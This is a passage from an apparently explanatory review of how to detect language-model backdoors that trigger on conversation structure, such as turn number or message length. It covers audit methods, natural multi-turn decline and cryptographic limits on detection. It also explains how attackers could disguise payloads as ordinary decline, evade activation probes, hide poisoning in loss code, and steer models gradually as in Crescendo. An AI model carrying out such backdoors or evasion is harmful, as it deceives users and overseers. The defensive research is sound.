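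The closest these studies come to a structural condition is "Increasing Pep", an AuditBench behaviour in which the model becomes much more enthusiastic as the conversation goes on. Petri triggered the behaviour, and its summaries directly described the growing enthusiasm. But the agents that read the summaries mistook it for sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user, and missed that it depended on how far the conversation had progressed.

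Increasing Pep isn't a backdoor as defined here, because the change is gradual and no threshold separates normal behaviour from the payload. Sheshadri and colleagues also didn't test whether the change depends on the number of turns or on what the user says. It is still a useful warning, because the agents looked for a fixed trait rather than a change between early and late turns. Someone reading transcripts one at a time could easily make the same mistake with a structural backdoor.

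Agents given the extra evidence in Petri's summaries succeeded in 30.9 percent of runs overall, compared with 35.5 percent for agents without it. The agents with summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that an agent can't identify a behaviour it never observes.

### How ordinary models change as a chat goes on

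Even a clean model may behave differently at a late turn. Laban and Hayashi measured this with 600 tasks in areas such as programming, arithmetic and summarising. They gave 15 models the same information in three ways: as a normal instruction, as a list of short points in one message, and as points that a simulated user revealed over several turns.

The tested models performed 39 percent worse on average when they received the information over several turns. When they received it as a list in one message, they kept 95.1 percent of their original performance, so rewording the information explains little of the loss. Strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 declined about as much as small ones.

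The researchers ran each task ten times and separated two kinds of decline:

> aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores
>
> unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16 percent, while unreliability rose by 112 percent. The models could often still do the task well, but their results varied much more between conversations. Good and bad runs of the same task differed by about 50 points out of 100. Reducing the randomness of the models' word choice to zero still left a gap of around 30 points.

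Laban and Hayashi attribute the decline to several behaviours. The models proposed full answers too early, made assumptions about missing details, and then relied on their earlier mistakes. They gave the most weight to the first and last messages and neglected those in the middle. Their answers also grew longer as they added to previous attempts.

The decline began as soon as the information was split over two turns. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting it into as many as eight parts made little further difference. Natural decline therefore appears to begin early in a conversation, though the experiment didn't test whether more than eight parts would change the result.

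Researchers have since disagreed about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models misunderstand what the user wants rather than lose ability. This fits the small fall in aptitude. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, write that even frontier models show the gap, but training can nearly close it. They trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to imitate, over several turns, the answers those models give when they receive all the information at once. The models then reached 92 to 100 percent of their single-turn performance.

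Such training might also weaken a turn-number backdoor if the training conversations reached the triggered turns, but the study didn't include backdoored models.

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, because parts of a model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. Users can also cause such a change deliberately, as in the Crescendo attack cited by Hasan and Hossain, which begins with harmless messages and gradually steers the model towards harmful ones.

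### Why a change at the ninth turn is ambiguous

A model's answers may be worse at turn nine than at turn one because of a turn-number trigger, a length trigger, accumulated misunderstandings, or a chat system that has dropped the early messages. If the model starts to comply with harmful requests, the cause could be a backdoor, weakened safeguards or a persuasive user.

A payload that degrades answers is the hardest to separate from ordinary decline. Lu and colleagues' version lowered the grades GPT-4 gave to late answers by 28 to 41 percent compared with the clean models. The ordinary models in Laban and Hayashi's study declined by 39 percent. The tasks and scales differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but since the drops are similar in size, a user accustomed to ordinary decline would probably have little reason to suspect an attack.

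The details of the decline give a tester more to work with than its size.

| Feature | Ordinary decline | One-sentence answers from turn nine |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Turn two | Turn nine |
| Best late answers | Slightly worse | Much worse, if the payload nearly always appears |
| Length of late answers | Tends to grow | Falls suddenly |
| Effect of restating the whole request | Partial recovery | Little or none expected |

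The last row comes from another of Laban and Hayashi's tests, in which the simulated user repeated all the information in a final message. GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 93.0 when it received the full instruction at the start. If a model's short answers depend on the turn number, a clearer message at the same turn shouldn't lengthen them. Starting a new chat is less informative, because it would help whether or not the turn number is the cause.

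An attacker who knew about these differences could imitate ordinary decline more closely. The payload could be a long answer that ignores the middle of the conversation, appearing in only half of the late replies. The best late answers would then stay good, as they do in a clean model. Only the timing would still be unusual, and individual results vary so much that a tester would have to average over many conversations to see it.

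For payloads that involve harmful requests, the content of the earlier turns can help show whether persuasion caused the model to comply. If the model complies after eight turns of gradual persuasion, persuasion is a likely cause. It is much less likely if the earlier messages were about recipes and train times, and the model refuses a request at turn eight but complies with the same request at turn nine. In that case, a clean model should refuse at both turns.

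### What ordinary use can reveal about released models

So far, researchers have described only structural backdoors that they planted in their own models. Experience with other models is more or less reassuring depending on the payload and how many people use those models.

A popular model that printed a strange sentence from the ninth turn onward would probably be exposed quickly. If its users behaved like those in WildChat, the sentence would appear in at least 37,000 of every million conversations, and some users would report it. A long period of ordinary use without such reports is therefore good evidence against an obvious payload tied only to the turn number.

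The same period is much weaker evidence against a payload that makes late answers somewhat worse, since users expect some decline in long chats. It is also weak evidence against a hybrid trigger, because ordinary users might never type the required string. If a few hundred people have downloaded a fine-tuned model from a public repository and most use it for single questions, even an obvious payload could go unreported.

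## What an audit of conversation structure would require

No published study appears to have had auditors search for a structural backdoor without knowing the trigger. An audit plan therefore has to combine steps that researchers have tried on known backdoors with inferences from how the triggers work. The effort required depends mostly on the trigger the attacker chose. A backdoor that needs only a late turn takes little effort to find, while one that also needs a secret phrase can take a great deal.

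### Triggers with no content condition

An auditor searching for a trigger has about a billion candidates if it is a two-token phrase but perhaps thirty if it is a turn number, and a single conversation goes through the turn numbers in order. A twelve-turn chat meets every condition of the form "turn k" or "turn k onward" for k up to 12, and every periodic condition with an interval of up to 12.

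Repeating the test chats a few times makes an audit less likely to miss a backdoor because a triggered reply happened to lack the payload. LLaMA had the lowest success rate in Lu and colleagues' main experiment, with about 4 percent of its triggered replies lacking the payload. If such misses are independent, an audit of three twelve-turn chats would miss a trigger set only for the twelfth turn about once in 16,000 audits. This step has good support because the researchers measured success by running backdoored models past the ninth turn and checking the replies, although they knew which sentence to look for and an auditor would not.

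A length threshold also takes only one test, using a message longer than the threshold. If the trigger is an exact length, trying every length from 1 to 4,000 tokens takes 4,000 messages with about 8 million tokens in total. Wen and colleagues found that an exact trigger can partly activate one token above or below its target, so testing every second length, with some repeats, might be enough. If the trigger is a band 50 tokens wide, one test every 50 tokens would be enough. Nobody has tried such a sweep on a model with an unknown trigger.

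### What depth costs

Suppose each turn adds c tokens, counting the user's message and the reply. At turn k the model has to process k × c tokens, because the chat system sends the whole history again. A chat of n turns therefore processes

> c + 2c + … + nc = c × n(n + 1)/2

tokens, compared with n × c for n separate single-turn chats. The ratio is (n + 1)/2, which is 6.5 for twelve turns. At 205 tokens per turn, the average in Lu and colleagues' short ninth-turn inputs, the long chat processes about 16,000 tokens and the twelve single turns about 2,460.

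The gap is wider if we count only input tokens, because each turn of the chat includes every earlier reply as input. With 50-token messages and 155-token replies, the twelve-turn chat has about 14,100 input tokens and the twelve single messages have 600.

Caching removes most of this extra computation. A system with a cache stores its internal results for earlier text and processes only the new tokens, so the long chat also comes to about 2,460. With a limit of a million tokens, an auditor could run about 4,900 single-turn tests, 62 twelve-turn chats without a cache, or 406 with one. Lu and colleagues argue that attackers can exploit this limit, since tests with more turns leave room for fewer and less varied cases. For a trigger based only on the turn number, variety hardly matters and 62 chats are far more than enough.

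### Writing the history in advance

An auditor can write the first eight turns in advance, including the assistant's replies, and add a ninth user message. The model then processes about 1,845 tokens and generates one reply. Running the same nine-turn chat live without a cache would require processing about 9,200 tokens and generating nine replies.

A prewritten history should activate a turn-number trigger, because Lu and colleagues trained on recorded dialogues in which the earlier replies came from the dataset, not the model. The auditor has to submit the history as separate messages so that the chat template puts its usual markers around each one. If the auditor pastes a transcript into a single user message, the model is still at its first turn. Some chat services accept only the user's side of the conversation, so the auditor has to go through every turn on those services.

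The shortcut can fail in several ways. In Zhang and colleagues' attack, the trigger is a word that the assistant wrote earlier, so a history by another author might never contain it. Replies written by the auditor would probably still work if they included the right word, since the poisoned examples also used replies written in advance. If the suspect model writes its own replies, the words it habitually uses can appear in the history.

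A single generated reply may also not show the payload. Xia and colleagues built one attack that spreads its steering over three replies and another that continues through open-ended conversation, with 15 targeted replies in each poisoned dialogue. The first reply in either attack might look harmless, so the auditor should let the model continue for several turns with a simulated user after the prewritten part.

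Finally, the model might detect that it didn't write the replies in the history. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that language models with chat training recognise and react to text they generated, and *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asked eight models whether someone had inserted text into their earlier replies. An attacker could try to train a backdoor that stays inactive when the model didn't write the earlier replies, although there seems to be no published example. To guard against this, the auditor could have the suspect model generate the first eight replies once and reuse the saved history.

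### Adding a content condition

A hybrid trigger makes the search much longer. Suppose one ordinary message in 10,000 meets the content condition. The number of late-turn messages needed for a 95 percent chance of at least one match is

> n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000

The payload doesn't always appear when both conditions hold, so at the lowest success rate for Lu and colleagues' hybrid, 95.64 percent, the number rises to about 31,300. Messages sent before the threshold turn don't count toward that number.

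The number of tokens an audit uses varies widely with how the auditor reaches those late turns. These figures are calculated assuming a threshold at the ninth turn and 205 tokens per turn.

| Method | Tokens per late turn | Tokens for 30,000 late turns |
|---|---|---|
| New nine-turn chat each time, no cache | 9,225 | 277 million |
| Sixteen-turn chats with eight late turns each, no cache | 3,485 | 105 million |
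| Prewritten eight-turn history, no cache | 1,845 | 55 million |
| The same history with a cache | 205 | 6 million |

Putting every message after the same history takes the least compute. This method would miss a trigger that also depends on something in the earlier turns, so the auditor should use several histories.

Testing a list of candidates is a better way to find a string like "cf" than sending random messages, because the string may appear in far fewer than one message in 10,000. In Lu and colleagues' hybrid, the string can appear anywhere in the message, so an auditor could put 50 candidates into each late-turn message and cover a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens in 640 messages. If the payload appeared, the auditor could identify the string in about six more steps by repeatedly halving the list. This method is untested, and a message full of odd strings might disrupt the model. It would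 also fail against Wen and colleagues' hybrid, where the input has to start with "cf".

A list of candidate triggers can help an auditor find one that an open search misses. Russinovich (2026), in *What the Model Cannot See*, trained models with 4 to 120 billion parameters to ignore any text between two secret markers. An auditor with access to the weights could measure how much attention the model paid to the marked text. Among 192 candidate pairs of markers, the true pair ranked first in every backdoored model tested. An open search that started from random tokens never found it. The trigger was textual, but a candidate list should also help with structural triggers, because an auditor can write down most of the plausible conditions in advance.

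### Covering many structural features

A trigger could also combine structural features, such as a late turn and an available shell tool. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Software testers have the same problem with programs that have many settings, and they often use covering arrays to solve it.

A covering array is a table with one test per row and one feature per column. An array has strength t if any t columns contain every combination of their values at least once (*New Covering Array Numbers*, 2017). At strength two, every pair of values from different features occurs together in some test. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) gives an example with four features of three values each, where 10 tests cover every pair and testing every combination would take 81. *A New Approach to Speed up Combinatorial Search Strategies* (2019) notes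 that nine tests are enough. A nine-row array for conversations could look like this:

| Test | Turn | Total tokens | Tools | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 600 | None | None |
| 2 | 1 | 2,000 | Search | Short |
| 3 | 1 | 8,000 | Shell | Long |
| 4 | 6 | 600 | Search | Long |
| 5 | 6 | 2,000 | Shell | None |
| 6 | 6 | 8,000 | None | Short |
| 7 | 12 | 600 | Shell | Short |
| 8 | 12 | 2,000 | None | Long |
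| 9 | 12 | 8,000 | Search | None |

A backdoor that needs the twelfth turn and a shell tool would activate in test 7. One that also needs a long system prompt would not activate in any of the nine tests, which cover only a third of the three-way combinations. Covering all of them takes at least 27 tests.

Other features, such as the order of speakers or the author of the longest message, would add columns. The number of tests grows slowly as they do. Sarkar, Colbourn and colleagues (2016), in *Partial Covering Arrays*, cite an upper bound proportional to

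> (t − 1) × vᵗ × log k

for k features with v values each. Twenty features with three values have about 3.5 billion combinations, but the bound for pairs is only about twice as high as for four features. Some combinations are impossible, such as a tool result in a chat without tools, and the auditor has to build the array around them.

Covering arrays have two weaknesses against an attacker. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* says that testing small combinations is enough for many real systems. Experience with those systems doesn't show what happens when an adversary picks the combination. The array also tests only the listed values. A trigger at the seventh turn falls between the listed values of 6 and 12, so the auditor should build the twelve-turn chats one turn at a time and read every reply. The gaps between listed lengths need separate tests.

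Chip designers face a closely related problem. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) describes malicious circuits that count events over many clock cycles before they activate, and warns that random testing may never activate them. Researchers have used covering arrays to look for hardware Trojans, according to *New Covering Array Numbers*. No one seems to have used them to look for structural backdoors in language models, where each test would also have to be repeated because the replies are partly random.

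### The attacker's choice of depth

A trigger set for a later turn escapes more tests but reaches fewer users. Based on the WildChat log, a trigger set for the eleventh turn would fire in about 37,000 of every million conversations. A trigger set after the thirtieth turn would be beyond Petri's default limit, but it would miss most of those conversations.

For triggers based on the turn number alone, this trade-off favours the auditor. Testing one 100-turn chat at 205 tokens per turn requires processing about a million tokens without a cache and about 20,000 with one. A trigger set deeper than 100 turns would fire in hardly any ordinary chats. An operator can also cap chats at the depth it has tested, which makes deeper triggers unreachable. Agents are harder to audit because one task can involve hundreds of steps.

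The trade-off is much weaker when the attacker doesn't depend on ordinary users. Wen and colleagues distinguish victims who activate the backdoor by accident from a colluding user who activates it on purpose. A colluding user can type a rare string and continue to the fiftieth turn, so the attacker loses nothing by making the condition hard to meet. The number of users reached is also a poor measure of harm if one success is enough, such as when the payload leaks a valuable system prompt.

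### Paired tests

An auditor can reach the trigger and still miss the backdoor if the payload resembles the usual decline in a model's responses over long chats. Paired tests can help tell the two apart by changing one feature of the conversation and keeping the rest as similar as possible. For length, Wen and colleagues suggest writing inputs with similar meanings at controlled lengths and looking for abrupt changes in the model's behavior.

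| Comparison | Structural backdoor | Ordinary drift | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same request at different depths | Sudden change at one turn or length | Gradual change, often from turn two | Tested on known backdoors |
| Same depth, different content | Change stays | Change varies with the task | Tested on other dialogue datasets |
| Usual template or a rewritten one | A turn-number payload mostly disappears | Decline remains or gets worse | First outcome tested, second inferred |
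| Suspect or clean model | Only the suspect changes | Both change | Tested with known clean versions |

For the first comparison, the auditor puts the same final request after histories of different depths. If the payload appears at turn twelve but not at turn one, testing turn six, then nine, then eight would locate a ninth-turn threshold. Removing turns also shortens the text, so the auditor should confirm the result by merging turns, which lowers the turn count but keeps the text. A gradual boundary, as in the length experiments, would span a range of turns rather than fall at a single one.

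The second comparison varies the subject, wording and difficulty at a fixed turn number. Ordinary drift should be milder when the last message restates everything the model needs, while a pure structural backdoor should have the same effect either way. If the change in behavior appears with only some texts, the cause could be a hybrid trigger or ordinary drift, and the other comparisons are needed to tell which.

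Rewriting the chat template damages ordinary answers too much to be a practical defence, but it can still serve as a diagnostic test, which doesn't require good answers. If a strange sentence appears at turn nine in the usual format and disappears in an unfamiliar one, that is strong evidence that the sentence depends on the template's markers. The test is much less informative about a payload that makes answers worse, because the unfamiliar format also makes them worse.

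Comparing the suspect with a clean model deals with drift most directly. The quantity to measure is

> excess change = (late − early score, suspect) − (late − early score, clean model)

In Lu and colleagues' grades for the payload that shortens answers, for example, the backdoored LLaMA's average fell by 1.95 points between the early and late turns, while the clean LLaMA's rose by 0.81, so the excess change was −2.76. The excess change for the other three models was between −2.0 and −3.0. If individual grades had a standard deviation of two points, an excess change of two points would be three standard errors from zero with 36 conversations in each of the four groups. An excess change of half a point would require 576 conversations per group to reach the same threshold.

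Without a clean reference, an auditor can easily misread a result. Russinovich asked one of the backdoored models whether a document mentioned something that the markers should have hidden, and it answered yes about 30 percent of the time. The original model answered yes to 34.8 percent of the same questions about clean documents, so the backdoored model's rate, which had looked like a leak, was not evidence of one.

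The best reference for a fine-tuned model is usually the public model it came from. Fine-tuning can change behaviour late in a conversation for harmless reasons, such as training only on short chats, so a second fine-tuned version of the same public model would help distinguish these changes from a backdoor. If the original developer planted the backdoor, there may be no clean version to compare against.

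### Detectors that use the weights

An auditor who can run the model with modified inputs can test the effect of length without changing the words, by spacing out the position numbers as Wen and colleagues did. If the threshold is unknown, the auditor could increase the spacing step by step and watch for a sudden change in behavior. With positions 40 apart, a 100-token message spans almost 4,000 positions. Wen and colleagues tried only spacings of two and three, on one model with a known trigger. Larger spacings may confuse any model, so the auditor has to run the same inputs through a clean model for comparison. This test probably wouldn't activate a trigger based on turn number, since the number of role markers stays the same.

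An auditor could also probe for the length signal, which the same backdoored model kept through to its last layer. The auditor could check whether a suspect model keeps this signal more strongly than a clean model that does the same task, or train a similar probe to distinguish the eighth turn from the ninth. No published work has tested either approach as a detector. A model might also keep length information for legitimate reasons, such as writing longer summaries of longer documents because users want them.

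Attackers can train against such probes. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) cites earlier work that defeated them by adding a loss term that penalised any visible difference between triggered and clean internal states. On a model trained this way, two standard detectors performed close to chance, while the paper's own method, which doesn't rely on activation patterns, worked almost perfectly.

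Russinovich found that hiding one signal can expose another. In a simpler version of the backdoor, a probe could identify the ignored text 57 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent by chance. Further training reduced the probe's accuracy to chance but made the attention paid to that text abnormally low. Three attempts to hide both signals either destroyed the backdoor or left it detectable. Russinovich doesn't claim that this trade-off is unavoidable, and nobody has tested it for triggers based on length or turn number. The trade-off is still a good reason to use several detectors.

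### Checking the data, the loss code and the targets

A developer who suspects that the training data is poisoned can measure how the replies change with the turn number and look for jumps between neighbouring turns. Useful features include average length, the share of refusals, the most common opening words and the number of tool calls. If 1,600 dialogues reach the eighth turn, 1,400 reach the ninth, and reply lengths have a standard deviation of 100 words, a drop of 25 words in average reply length is almost seven standard errors.

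Checking many features produces false alarms. Comparing 20 features across 14 pairs of neighbouring turns takes 280 tests, and about three would pass at the 1 percent significance level by chance. The developer should use a stricter cutoff or confirm each jump on held-out data. A hybrid trigger would weaken the signal, because only a few of the late replies would be poisoned.

None of these statistics would reveal Lu and colleagues' attack, because its payload text exists only while the tampered loss code is running. A log made before that code runs would show only the clean replies. The developer therefore has to log the targets at the point where the code compares them with the model's predictions, and explain any target that doesn't match a stored reply.

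Code review should focus on any part of the loss calculation that depends on a turn's position. Ordinary chat training often reads the role tags to separate the assistant's words from the user's, but it rarely needs to count turns and use a different target after the eighth. A developer who recomputes the loss with independent code should include dialogues longer than any plausible threshold, since the largest discrepancy would appear in their late turns. This is an inference from the attack's published design, as Lu and colleagues didn't test code review.

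### Theoretical limits on detection

Some backdoors can defeat a careful auditor even in principle. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two such results for classifiers, under standard cryptographic assumptions. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, and the exact definition depends on the auditor's access to the model.

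| Auditor's access | Result | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | No efficient auditor can find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ | Any classifier |
| All weights and the training data | No efficient auditor can tell the backdoored model from a clean one | Random Fourier features and random one-hidden-layer networks |

The first result uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a check that passes only if the input contains a valid signature, which only someone with the secret key can produce. Comparing the suspect model with a clean one doesn't help, because the auditor can't construct an input that makes them differ. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help the auditor make new ones either.

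This limit doesn't protect a trigger based only on the turn number. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an undetectable backdoor's triggering inputs must be vanishingly rare in the normal data, and a condition that several percent of ordinary chats meet is far too common. A hybrid that needed both a late turn and a valid signature could be undetectable to someone with only query access, but only because of the signature.

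The second result is more worrying for code review. The attacker runs the correct training algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers, so checking the data, code and targets would not reveal the tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers and require a proof that the training ran correctly. Such proofs take considerably more work than the training itself, and they apply only when the client has specified the training algorithm.

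But the second result doesn't cover today's chat models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proof requires a single-layer network with weights from a known random distribution, whereas pretrained models have many layers and no such known distribution. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models with a cryptographic method that hides how a program works. The 2026 paper describes that method as still impractical.

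Poisoned data gives the attacker less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if an attacker can plant a trigger rule purely through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can reconstruct it. The defender can run the attacker's training procedure on those examples to produce a model that has learned the rule.

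Experiments with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof. When the secret rule was simple, the backdoored models followed it with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender reconstructed it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. When the rule was cryptographically hard, both accuracies stayed at about chance level, 50 percent.

Kaneko's theorem is about reconstructing a trigger, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and it assumes the defender already has examples of triggered inputs. If the trigger depends only on turn number or length, an auditor can produce these examples by running long conversations, provided the payload is recognisable. For content triggers, Kaneko also tried to obtain the examples through trigger inversion. This worked for rules that required up to eight strings at once, though it often took more data, and it mostly failed at ten. For a hybrid trigger,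 the auditor would have to run trigger inversion on prompts preceded by a long conversation.
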